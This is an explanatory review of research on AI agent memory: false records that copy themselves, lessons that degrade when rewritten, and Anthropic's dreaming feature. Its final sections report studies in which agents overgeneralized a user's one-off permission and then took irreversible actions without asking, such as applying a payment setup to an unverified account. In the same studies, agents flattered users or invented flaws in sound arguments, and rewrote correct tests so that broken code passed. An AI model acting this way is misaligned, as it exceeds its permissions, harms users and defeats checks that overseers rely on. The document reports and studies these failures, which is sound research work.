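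The lessons also helped on new customer-service tasks. An agent with no memory succeeded on 76.4% of them, and an agent with lessons from its own single attempts succeeded on 76.5%. The success rate rose to 81.1% with lessons from one model's four attempts and to 85.1% with lessons from Execute-Distill-Verify.

The vote added only a small part of the benefit. When agents returned to the retail tasks they had learned from, success rose from 82.9% with simple self-reflection to 87.1% with the new design but no vote, and to 88.6% with the vote. When a single model filled every role, including voting, success still reached 86.6–87.1%. Comparing several attempts may matter more than using different models, but the experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't confirm this.

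The vote raised the share of correct lessons in the store, from about 80% of those proposed to 96.5% of those approved. But the reviewers also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

The voting figures allow a rough test of whether the reviewers made the same mistakes. One reviewer missed 40% of the bad lessons and the other missed 32%. If their misses were unrelated, 12.8% of the bad lessons would get past both reviewers (0.40 × 0.32). The actual figure was 12%, so their misses seem to have overlapped no more than chance would predict. Asadolahi and colleagues' condition requires this independence, which their panel of GPT-5.4 models lacked. The most likely reason for the difference is that Zhu and colleagues' reviewers could consult the rules and the tool responses. The match could be partly luck, since Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that missing counts make the uncertainty hard to judge.

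A second experiment tested what to do with a bad lesson that is already in the store. When the agent retrieved one, it succeeded 40% of the time. Removing the lesson raised the success rate to 55%, and correcting it raised the rate to 65%, with 60 runs in each condition. A clerk who finds the false income limit in the housing agent's store should therefore correct it instead of just deleting it.

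Execute-Distill-Verify processes 85% more text than simple self-reflection while building the memory, but afterwards the agent needs about a fifth less text per task than it would without memory. Zhu and colleagues caution that different models can still share errors and that the reviewers never rerun a task to test a lesson. The researchers also froze the memory before testing, so their results don't cover an agent that keeps adding lessons for months.

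### Judging a source by what one already believes

An agent's beliefs can also distort how it grades its sources. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) uses simulations to study how to reach accurate beliefs without knowing how good the evidence is. One strategy is to judge a source by outcomes, as when a company compares the results of its pregnancy test with who later turns out to be pregnant. Another is to judge it by expectations, so that a claim that fits existing beliefs raises trust in the source and a surprising claim lowers it.

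*Knowledge through social networks* (2024) gives the example of someone who hears a person say that the Earth is flat. The listener becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and also thinks less of the speaker. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust similarly rated websites by whether their facts seemed true.

This is reasonable as long as the existing beliefs are good. Suppose the housing agent is 80% sure that the limit is 80,000 dollars and thinks the only alternative is 90,000. It opens the programme page, which it thinks is equally likely to be a good source that is right 90% of the time or a useless one that is right half the time. The page gives 90,000. By the rules of probability, the agent's belief in 90,000 should rise from 20% to 37%, and its confidence that the page is a good source should fall from 50% to 34%. If the page had given 80,000, that confidence should have risen to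 60%.

The more certain the agent already is of a false figure, the less it learns from a page that gives the true one. If its note "limit confirmed in two places" had made it 99% sure of the false figure, its confidence in the page would fall to 18%, and its belief in the true figure would rise only from 1% to about 2%.

*Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018), which describes a simulation model, reports that judging sources by how well their claims match one's expectations fails systematically in unfavourable conditions. With accurate enough background knowledge, however, this strategy can do better than giving sources a fixed level of trust. People seem to use it too. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated sources as more reliable after those sources made claims the participants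 expected.

In the 2024 simulations, Hahn and colleagues compared groups of agents that adjusted their trust in this way with groups that gave every source the same moderate trust. The two kinds of agent were about equally accurate on average. But in the groups that adjusted their trust, some agents became almost certain that a claim was true while others became almost certain it was false. This happened even when the agents never communicated, whereas agents with fixed trust split this way only when they communicated. Communication made the splits more common, especially in large networks.

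These simulated agents only did simple probability calculations, so they are only loosely comparable to language models. Still, the beliefs of two copies of the housing agent could diverge in the same way if one happened to read the blog first and the other read the programme page first. Each would keep finding that the source it trusted most matched its own beliefs. Fixed trust reduced accuracy only slightly in the simulations, so the office could give every unfamiliar source the same moderate rating until somebody has checked some of its claims.

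## A memory store that fills with its own errors

Inflated self-grades can push wrong records up the ranking, but a store can also fill with errors when nobody grades anything. The agent only has to save its answers and read them back later. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, reduced this loop to its simplest form to find out where it leads. (They are a different team from Chen, Bai and Yuille, who tested how web agents respond to bad advice.)

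In the main experiment, each store began with ten records about one invented fact, such as the revenue of a made-up company. Nine of them gave a false figure that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each step, the software picked eight records at random, showed them to a language model and asked for the figure, without warning it about errors. The software then saved the answer as a new record, and repeated this for 150 steps. Nobody attacked the store or deleted anything from it, so every false record after the first nine came from the model.

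The housing office could easily create similar conditions. If nine of its agent's ten notes on heat-pump grants give an outdated income limit, the agent will retrieve the old figure for most questions and save each answer as another note.

### How often the model copies a falsehood

The false share of a store is the fraction of its records that are false. The copy function is the chance that the model writes a false record, given how many of the records it has just retrieved are false. Chen and colleagues measured it by counting what each model wrote after each kind of draw. These are the results for two of their five models, across 44 invented topics:

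| False records among the eight retrieved | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B writes a false record | 3% | 3% | 4% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Granite 4.1 8B writes a false record | 1% | 23% | 40% | 59% | 86% | 100% |

Whether a store gets better or worse depends on how this chance compares with the current false share. Suppose a store has 40 records and 20 are false. If the model has a 30% chance of writing a falsehood next, the store will then have 20.3 false records out of 41 on average, or 49.5%. With a 70% chance, it will have 20.7, or 50.5%. In general, the average change in the false share is

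$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{chance of a false write} - \text{current false share}}{\text{number of records after the write}}$$

Under the drift equation, a model that is wrong 30% of the time lowers the share of false records in a store that is half false, but raises it in a store that is 10% false. Because the equation divides by the store's size, each new record changes that share less as the store grows.

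In a nearly clean store, the equation implies that errors spread if the model copies a retrieved false record more often than one time in n, where n is the number of records it retrieves. Suppose one record in 100 is false and the agent retrieves eight at a time. About 8% of its draws will include a false record. If the model always copied the error, about 8% of new records would be false, and the false share of the store would grow. If it copied the error one time in eight, about 1% of new records would be false, and the share would stay the same. An agent that retrieves 20 records is more likely to draw an error, so its threshold is lower, at one time in 20.

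Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities from Wikidata, a public database, planting another real capital as the false answer. In stores that began with one false record in ten, the threshold correctly predicted the direction in 353 of 360 runs.

That number makes the prediction look a little better than it was. At least 19 of these stores ended up mostly false, but the great majority improved, so someone who always guessed "improves" could have been right up to 341 times. The researchers also measured each model's copying during the same run whose direction they were predicting, so an office couldn't have made the same prediction on the first day. The result is still good evidence that the arithmetic describes the loop.

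### Why the average describes so few stores

Small early differences can grow quickly. Suppose Gemma's first two answers are true. The store now has nine false records out of twelve, and a draw of eight will usually include two or three true ones. Based on the table, the chance that Gemma's next answer is false is about 28%, far below the 75% share of false records, so the store improves rapidly. If the first two answers are false instead, only one of the twelve records is true. The chance that the next answer is false is then about 95%, slightly above the 92% share of false records, and it rises further as the true record becomes less likely to be drawn.

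Two of Gemma's 44 runs are the most extreme examples of this. In both, the model first saw seven false records and one true one. In one run it answered with the true figure and went on to do so in 148 of the 150 steps, and 7% of the store's records were false at the end. In the other it copied the false figure and never gave the true one, and 99% of the records were false at the end.

The five models together completed 220 runs. The store ended up less than 31% false in 39 runs, more than 51% false in 173, and in between in the other eight. Half of all runs finished at 98% or higher. The average was 79%, but an office shouldn't plan around that figure, because only 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of it.

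This split occurs partly because copying increases as false records accumulate. When the researchers replaced the model with a program that wrote falsehoods 30% of the time, regardless of what it retrieved, 113 of 300 stores finished between 35% and 50% false. The models' stores rarely finished in that range.

But the copy function doesn't fully explain which runs recover. Gemma copied a lone false record only 3% of the time, so a store with one false record in ten should nearly always recover, but in a separate test, 10 of 20 such stores ended up mostly false. The most likely reason is that the 3% came from stores that started out mostly false. In those stores, only runs that were already recovering retrieved just one false record, so the figure leaves out the topics on which Gemma did badly.

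The topic seems to matter a great deal. In one set of runs on nine topics, all five models ended with contaminated stores on four topics and cleaner ones on the other five. Perhaps the models favour one of the two invented figures for reasons unrelated to its truth, and repeat it whenever they see it. Chen and colleagues tested and rejected several explanations of their own, and left the cause open.

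### How false a store can get

A store that never deletes anything has a ceiling on its false share, because its original true records always remain. The main experiment began with ten records, nine of them false. If the model adds 150 false ones, the false share is

$$\frac{9 + 150}{10 + 150} = \frac{159}{160} = 99.4\%$$

Of Gemma's 44 runs, 28 finished exactly at the ceiling. Adding 40 verified true records lowers the ceiling to 159 false records out of 200, or 79.5%, so the store could still be mostly false. Lowering it to half would take 158 verified records in all, which makes this an inefficient way to protect a store. Verified records help more by changing what the model reads, and so what it writes next.

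The true answer also remains available in a contaminated store, though a single attempt may miss it. In a separate test of four models, using stores that were 90% false, a single attempt gave the true answer 13–23% of the time. When the researchers made eight attempts, each with a new random draw, the true answer came up at least once for 63–75% of the topics.

The housing office could therefore ask the agent an important question several times, with different records each time, and have a clerk check any disagreement. This works only while the agent's answers still vary, and in the simulations of AI search the answers had stopped varying.

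### Stronger models and familiar facts

Chen and colleagues call a run captured if its memory store ends up mostly false. Among the stronger models, all 20 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs and 14 of 20 GPT-4o runs were captured, or 85% overall. Before the test, the researchers had predicted less than half, because they expected stronger models to resist capture. Both models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, and 20 runs each is a small sample.

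Still, greater intelligence alone probably wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody can work out an invented company's revenue by reasoning. A careful person who saw seven records with the false figure and one with the correct figure, and had no other information, would probably choose the false one too. A better agent would need to check another source, which the experiment didn't allow.

Models repeated false records less often when they knew the facts well. Before the tests with real capitals, the researchers asked each model the questions without any records to see which answers it already knew. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models repeated the falsehood 41% of the time for the third of facts they knew best, 71% for the third they knew least well, and 100% for invented facts.

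The invented companies therefore exaggerate the danger for well-known facts. But they may be a fair guide to the housing agent's situation, since a model is unlikely to have learned this year's income limit for a local grant. It might even have learned last year's limit, which would support the false notes.

### Four ways to protect the store

The researchers tried four remedies, and wrote down what they expected before running each one. The first was to add verified true records. They gave each store 15 of them and varied only when the records arrived:

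| When the 15 verified records arrived | Runs captured |
|---|---|
| At the beginning | 20% |
| Evenly through the run | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Each row covers only 15 runs, so one run changes a percentage by almost seven points. But the order was the same in all five models and in a much larger test with 45 verified records and 220 runs per schedule. In that test, the average false share at the end was about 46% with early verification, 52% with even spacing and 60% with late verification. These averages also don't show individual outcomes, but they are good enough to compare the schedules.

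Adding true records early works better because the store is still small. When nine of its ten records are false, fifteen true ones reduce the false share from 90% to 36%. When 159 of 160 are false, the same fifteen reduce it only to 91%. By then, the model has also written most of its answers, so the new records can't improve them.

The housing office should therefore do much of its checking in the first days after the income limits change. An audit at the end of the year would cost as much, but by then the agent would have answered most of the residents.

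The second remedy was a consistency filter, which saved an answer only if it agreed with most of the retrieved records. It helped every model when one record in ten was false at the start, but harmed every model when nine in ten were. In a follow-up with mostly false stores, three models' stores ended up 73%, 75% and 93% false on average without the filter, and all three reached 99.4% with it. The filter had rejected true answers because they disagreed with the false majority, so even the models that were better at recovering could not recover.

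Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this filter was very crude. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a better one, which checks a new fact against its source material before admitting it to memory. It reduced contamination by 20–62% in two sets of real conversations, and the benefit depended mainly on how capable the checking model was. As in the timing experiment, they found that mistakes admitted early affect the quality of the store much later.

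The two results are compatible because the filters compare new records with different things. Suppose the housing agent reads the programme's page and writes a note with the correct limit of 90,000 dollars. A filter that compares the note with nine old notes will reject it, while one that compares it with the page will accept it. Zhang and Li's method would still accept a faithful copy of the installer's mistake, and they caution that consistency can't replace authoritative fact-checking.

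The third remedy was to label each record with its origin. The researchers expected this to reduce capture in mostly false stores, but it did in only two of the five models. In one model, the labels cut the rate of copying falsehoods from 80% to 22%, while in another they raised it from 31% to 58%. The labels often failed because they gave little indication of which records were true, since the model's own answers were about as reliable as the records it had read.

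Labels that tracked the truth helped. When the researchers scrambled the labels to make them uninformative, the results were closer to those with deliberately misleading labels than to the midpoint between misleading and accurate ones. Adding an uninformative label may therefore be worse than adding none. "Written by the agent" is a weak warning in a store where the agent wrote nearly everything, including the corrections. "Confirmed by phone with the programme on 8 January" is much more useful, provided the call took place.

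The fourth remedy replaced one of the eight retrieved records with the model's own previous answer. This seemed to help slightly but inconsistently in mostly true stores, and it made no clear difference in mostly false ones.

### How much depends on the way records are retrieved

The main experiments picked records at random, but most real agents rank them by how well they match the question. When Chen and colleagues switched to a common method that ranks records by similarity of meaning, capture fell from 53% to 3% in stores that began with one false record in ten, and rose from 93% to 100% in stores that began with nine in ten.

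Ranking had this effect because it kept returning the same eight records, which reinforced whatever they contained. Random draws sometimes include the few errors in a mostly true store, or the few true records in a mostly false one. Whether ranking helps or harms the housing office therefore depends on whether the first notes are right.

A better search method wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The question "What is the income limit?" matches a note that gives $80,000 exactly as well as one that gives $90,000. When the researchers tried a standard keyword method on several sample stores, every record about the topic tied and the software returned the eight oldest, so a correction would never have come up. Putting the newest records first wouldn't reliably fix this, because in a busy store most of the newest records are the agent's repetitions of its old answer.

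These stores are also artificial because all their records answer the same question, whereas most agents store notes about many things. Asadolahi and colleagues looked for the same kind of loop in their database agent, whose error rate rose as it retrieved more wrong records. They found that corruption in its memory was substantial but didn't grow unchecked. One plausible reason is that a wrong query for one question can't simply be reused as the answer to the next. The gap in error rates between entirely wrong and entirely clean retrievals was larger when the agent retrieved more records, at 15 percentage points with one record and 33 with eight.

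Nobody knows how often agents in everyday use end up with captured stores. There is at least one clear example of a lasting false belief outside these experiments, in a simulated world. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learn by writing notes in memory files. One was among the worst in its group at building towers, even though it knew how to get blocks. It had written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief, its towers became significantly taller. Other agents had recorded different false beliefs or none, so comparing their notes might have exposed the error.

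### Stores that replace old records

*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits an agent's memory to four slots for each task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most recent failure, and an older failure that has proved useful. A suitable new record replaces an old one.

Replacement changes the mathematics, because a false record can now leave. Let $a$ be the chance that a good slot turns bad at each update, and $b$ the chance that a bad slot turns good. In the long run, the number of slots going bad must match the number being fixed, which gives

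$$\text{long-run share of bad slots} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If 2% of good slots turn bad at each update and 18% of bad ones turn good, the store settles at 10% bad, whether it starts entirely good or entirely bad. A bad record lasts between five and six updates on average. Yang and colleagues prove that the long-run share of bad slots is at most $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the highest possible rate of going bad and $b$ is the lowest possible rate of repair. In a store that never deletes, early records stay forever, so the first few writes can determine how much of the store ends up bad.

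They also tested the design on 500 operating-system tasks. They first removed the useful content from 10% of the stored records but left the titles, so that the agent would still retrieve them. The agent replaced most of these blanks within three rounds. After ten rounds, blanks made up 0.15% of its memory, compared with 1.02% for a similar system that kept adding records instead of replacing them. The agent that replaced records also completed slightly more tasks, 82.0% compared with 79.2%.

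A blank record is a much easier problem than a plausible falsehood, though, and software could check whether each of these tasks had succeeded. The repair rate $b$ depends on that kind of check. The housing agent gets no feedback after a wrong answer, so its $b$ could be close to zero, and then the formula gives a store that is almost entirely bad. Replacement could even be worse than never deleting anything, because it could remove the one note with the correct limit.

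Even with a reliable signal, the system can credit the wrong records, because when an agent retrieves several records and succeeds, all of them receive credit, including any that contributed nothing. Yang and colleagues found that encouraging the comparison system to try neglected records raised the average number of times the blanks received credit from 3.7 to 7.2. Exploration can therefore promote useless records, even though it helps search engines discover good pages. The researchers acknowledge that measuring $a$ and $b$ properly would require running the same tasks with and without individual records, so an office can't yet use their formula to predict its error rate.

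Removing a bad record may also come too late. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects what an agent does from one that the agent then writes into a new note. Once the agent has written the error into a new note, deleting the original isn't enough to remove it. If the housing agent replaces its false note but keeps 30 answers based on it, the office has to correct those too, which is only practical if each answer records the note it came from.

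## Agents that rewrite their notes into rules

Long-running agents can't reread their whole logs of what they did and saw, so many condense them into lessons. After each task, or every few tasks, a language model rereads the log and writes a short lesson from it. Later, the model merges some lessons and generalizes others. A good lesson is quicker to read than the attempts behind it, and it can help with tasks that don't quite match any of them.

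When an agent condenses its notes into rules, it can easily drop the conditions under which a lesson held. Suppose the grant programme's website is down one morning, and a clerk tells the housing agent to take the income limit from a printed leaflet until the site is back. The agent's first note records this correctly. A week later the agent merges it with two other notes about income questions into one rule, "Take income limits from the leaflet." Nobody has told the agent anything false, and the log of that morning still contains the full instruction. But the agent now reads the rule instead of the log, so it will keep using the leaflet after the limits change.

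### How Claude's dreaming works

Anthropic launched a feature called dreaming in May 2026 for Claude Managed Agents, its service for developers who run agents on its platform. Claude's dreaming writes a new memory store, whereas OpenClaw's process of the same name scores notes to decide which to promote. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, agents add to their stores a little at a time as they work, so duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries build up.

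A dream is a background job that tidies an agent's memory store, typically in minutes to a few hours. The model reads one memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it found across sessions. Developers can tell it what to focus on or preserve. The original store doesn't change, so a developer who dislikes the new one can discard it. Dreaming is still a research preview.

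Reading the transcripts lets the model check a note against what happened. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that notes need checking because an agent must decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on that article, describes an example from the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had recorded the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap and walking in circles. During a dream, the model compared the note with the session logs, found the mistake and rewrote the note. Claude later got through that part of the game.

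This can work when the logs contain the answer. The housing agent opened the programme's page but missed the limit in the table, so the model could find the right figure during a dream by rereading that transcript carefully. It couldn't if the agent had opened only the installer's blog. Each dream also has a cap on transcripts, which an office with 50 sessions a day would reach in two days. For anything older, the model would have only the notes.

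Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value is sensible for things that change, such as a user's address, but riskier when the newest entry is a mistake. If a clerk confirms a limit of 90,000 dollars on Monday and the agent misreads a page on Friday, the agent could replace the confirmed limit with a wrong one.

Anthropic reports that Harvey, a company that uses agents for legal drafting, saw completion rates rise about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the agents must have finished at most about one task in six beforehand. They remembered, among other things, workarounds for file types and quirks of particular tools. Such lessons are probably among the safest to save, because a workaround that fails usually fails visibly. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks Harvey tested, or separate the effect of dreaming from the effect of having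 any memory.

Being selective about what to record seems to help too. 杨 also reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, recorded almost every battle, item and character in the game. After 10,000 steps it had 413 memory files and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and tested rules, and won four badges. But Fable 5 is much more capable, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its progress came from keeping fewer notes.

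### Failing puzzles it had already solved

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewriting does damage even when the experience behind the lessons is correct. They used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

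The researchers picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then went through them one by one with the correct solutions available, and updated its written lessons after each puzzle. When it attempted the same puzzles with those lessons in front of it, it solved only 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the main text and graphs give it as the share it solved.)

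Chance is unlikely to explain any of the fall in score, even though the test used only puzzles the model had already solved, which guaranteed a perfect starting score. In a control, GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single pass and still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least once in ten tries without memory. Its average score was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. Scores varied by about five points between runs, so chance could explain the first drop but not the much larger second one.

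Zhang's web page about the same study, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, shows how individual lessons got worse. One lesson, from puzzles in which the solver has to recolour the largest object, originally mentioned "max size". After fifty rewrites, it referred only to the maximum of an unspecified numeric attribute, so it no longer helped to solve the puzzle.

Another lesson, from a text game about school science called ScienceWorld, was that changing the state of a substance might require a lighter, fire or oven. That is true of melting and boiling, but the lesson no longer included the limits on when it applies, so it also covered freezing, which requires cooling.

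According to Zhang, this happens because the model generates each rewrite as new text based on its own previous version. Specific details are the hardest words to predict, so they are the most likely to drop out, and the lesson drifts towards the model's prediction of what a good lesson looks like. This explanation fits the examples well, but the experiments measured how well agents performed with the lessons rather than which words disappeared.

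### Why one rewrite is better than many

The same records can produce good or bad lessons, depending on when the model rewrites them. Zhang and colleagues compared schedules in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. Lessons worked best when the model read all the records for one type of chore together, and worse when it read every type together. Lessons updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than lessons written in a single pass over the whole collection.

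An agent in everyday use normally has to work batch by batch, because next week's tasks haven't happened yet. An office that kept its logs could get closer to the single pass by having the model write its lessons from scratch from the logs each month, instead of editing last month's version.

A further test on the grid puzzles separated the possible causes. GPT-5.4 received the same records in the same order each time, but the researchers changed what it could see or do when it updated its lessons:

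| What the model could do | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call editing lessons in place the most damaging single step, but their figures could also mean that the model did more harm by basing new lessons on bad old ones. Banning edits gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons gained another 20 points. Letting the model delete lessons also helped, which suggests that it could recognize at least some of its worst ones. Even the best way of writing lessons did worse than the raw records, so some information was probably lost in the first summary.

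A single bad lesson can hurt an agent's performance a lot. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one saved procedure led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something. Removing that procedure alone raised the agent's success rate. Learning from more examples didn't fix such problems. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples but 0.20 with lessons from 128, which was no better than its score with no memory.

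The researchers then gave four models full control of their memory, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete it. All four improved at first and declined later. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 28% without memory, 40% at its best and 18% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory.

Measuring a decline from the highest of several scores exaggerates it, because the highest score is partly luck. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and finished at 68%. A lucky peak can't explain the ten-point drop from its starting score.

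### Keeping the raw records

In another experiment, agents could keep a raw record, delete it or condense it into a lesson. They filled most of their space with raw records and wrote few lessons. They were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything, but agents that could only keep or delete raw records did at least as well as they did. When agents could read the lessons but not the raw records, their accuracy fell to what it was without memory.

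Raw records also did well on more ordinary tasks. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all the raw logs, and between 58% and 85% with published methods for turning logs into lessons. But in AppWorld, where agents use simulated everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one of the lesson-writing methods and no more than 70% with raw logs.

When the agents in the puzzle experiment kept raw records, they still chose which ones to delete. Keeping raw records also can't be a permanent solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that logs grow without limit and that agents will eventually need a way to draw general lessons from them.

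Raw records also preserve mistakes. Many of the raw records in this study came with correct solutions, but the false records that filled the stores in Chen and colleagues' experiments were saved answers that nobody had summarized. If the housing agent logs a conversation in which it gave the wrong limit, the log preserves that error. A raw record keeps the conditions attached to a lesson, but somebody still has to check whether the answer was right.

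### How an error outlives the rule that caused it

A deleted error can survive in notes that the agent wrote later, and a deleted rule can also come back through the logs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this error reproduction. If the housing agent follows its leaflet rule for a month before a clerk deletes the rule, the logs from that month still show the agent consulting the leaflet, answering and receiving no complaint. The next time the model looks for patterns in its logs, it may well conclude that the leaflet is the normal source for income limits and write the same rule again without seeing the deleted one.

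The researchers looked for signs of this in their own agents. They flagged a rule as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. They then traced which later rules came from logs written while a suspect rule was in use. In most of the six settings they examined, those later rules were more likely to be suspect, by up to 55 percentage points.

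This is weak evidence for the loop. If a kind of task is difficult, an earlier rule about it and a later one will both look suspect, even if neither is wrong. The paper also doesn't report how many rules were in each group. The researchers describe the pattern as consistent with error reproduction and don't claim to have shown that one bad rule caused the next.

The paper also reports the immediate effect of incorrect rules. On 30 AppWorld tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The difference between no rules and incorrect rules is about one task. In this small test, incorrect rules did little immediate harm, and the agent mainly missed out on the help that correct rules would have given.

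### Writing guidance for one task and throwing it away

The proposed remedy, called anti-persistence, is to save records of what happened but not the agent's conclusions. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks. It can use them as they are or have the model turn them into one of three kinds of guidance: patterns of action from past successes, an overall plan based on successes, or warnings based on failures. It chooses among these options based on what has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra work of writing guidance. After the task, the agent saves the new log and discards any guidance it wrote.

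This avoids the difficulty Anthropic describes, because the agent writes its lesson after seeing the task. If a resident asks about income limits while the programme's website is working, the model can read the log of the clerk's instruction about the leaflet and notice that it was for an outage.

The researchers tested the design in nine settings, using three models on each of three text-based benchmarks. The agents built up memory over ten rounds of practice and then attempted tasks they hadn't practised.

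| What the agent saves | Average success |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Raw records and rules | 49.3% |
| Raw records only | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Temporary guidance had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings. The two exceptions both used Google's Gemma model. In ALFWorld, an older method called Reflexion, in which an agent writes reflections on its failures, scored 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for temporary guidance. In ScienceWorld, an agent that saved both records and rules scored 56.3%, compared with 54.1% for temporary guidance. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

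A more direct test kept the guidance step and changed only whether the agent saved the guidance. The agent did better in all four settings when it discarded the guidance. With Llama 4 Scout in ALFWorld, the success rate was 54.7% when the agent discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it. The lower rate was slightly below that of a basic agent without memory. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was only 3.3 points. Writing lessons therefore seems useful, and much of the harm comes from saving them.

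The agent made about as many model calls with this design as with the others. It averaged 9.3 per task, compared with 9.5 when it used only raw records. It sometimes skipped the guidance step, and in some settings good guidance helped it finish sooner.

Throwing away guidance also discards good rules. The researchers tried to avoid this by having GPT-5.5 review new rules before an agent saved them. In WebShop, an agent that relied on saved rules succeeded 46.0% of the time with this review, up from 38.7% without it. But when they gave the approved rules to the agent with temporary guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so rules that pass a review can evidently still hurt performance.

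Anti-persistence doesn't fully break the loop either, because bad guidance still affects what the agent does, and those actions stay in the log. The agent also learns what kind of guidance to write by seeing whether past tasks succeeded. All three benchmarks report success or failure automatically, but the housing agent rarely finds out whether a task succeeded.

### Small favours that become standing rules

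Agents also write notes about what their users want. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent carries such a note into a situation the user never had in mind. Nobody in their experiments attacked the agent or asked for anything harmful.

In the first experiment, a user asked an agent to do one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In one run, the note read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions."

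Liang and colleagues write $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ for the situations in which the user's instruction applies, and $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ for the situations that the agent's note covers. A note is too broad when

$$\operatorname{sc}(m)\setminus\operatorname{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

A note that is broader than its instruction covers at least one situation that the instruction didn't. The researchers had an AI judge rate instructions and notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes by five Claude models, 93% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. Two other AI judges gave ratings within one level of the first judge's for at least 94% of the notes.

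Like the false income limit, an overly broad note can score well when notes are rated by past success. Suppose 95% of the housing agent's jobs are tidying files and 5% are letters telling residents whether they qualify. The note "don't ask for confirmation" suits the tidying jobs, but it also means every letter goes out unchecked.

The agents then received high-stakes tasks in a simulation. In one, a user asked the agent to apply a routine payment setup, but it would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten runs without memory, but applied the setup in all ten runs when it had its own note from a file-deletion chore.

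The table shows how often each model took an irreversible action without asking the user, across 100 everyday tasks such as cancelling a care visit. All the notes and transcripts came from coding tasks.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript of the chore | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
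| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Notes about feedback distorted the models' judgement. Some users said they were tired of reassurance and blamed a setback, such as a failed exam, on people being too gentle about their work. The agents turned this into notes about being strict. When the agents later reviewed 40 sound arguments a user had submitted, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find a flaw in about 1% of them without memory and about 60% with its notes. Requests for kindness had the opposite effect. When choosing between two poems, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker one 21% of the time without memory and 55% with notes from those conversations.

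An agent that weighs evidence needs to recognize sound arguments. These notes changed the agent's verdict on an argument, even though the user had only said how they liked to receive criticism.

A third experiment concerned software tests, which are normally a good outside check. In ten practice sessions, the code was right and its test was out of date, so the agent correctly changed the test. It then met cases where the test was right and the code was broken. In 3% of runs without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. With its notes, it did so in 82% of runs. In one case, a faulty permission check let an unknown type of user delete things, and several agents often rewrote the test to require this, so the test would fail if somebody fixed the code.

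### Why narrow notes and raw transcripts don't solve it

The transcripts in the first experiment preserved the whole conversation, including how minor the chore was, but they still made every model in the table less careful. The effect was usually smaller than with notes. But on tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a transcript or a note. An agent can therefore fail to apply a condition even when the record it reads still includes it.

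Zhang and colleagues showed that raw records keep details an agent needs to solve a puzzle. This case for raw records is limited because Liang and colleagues' agents overgeneralized even when they had the relevant details.

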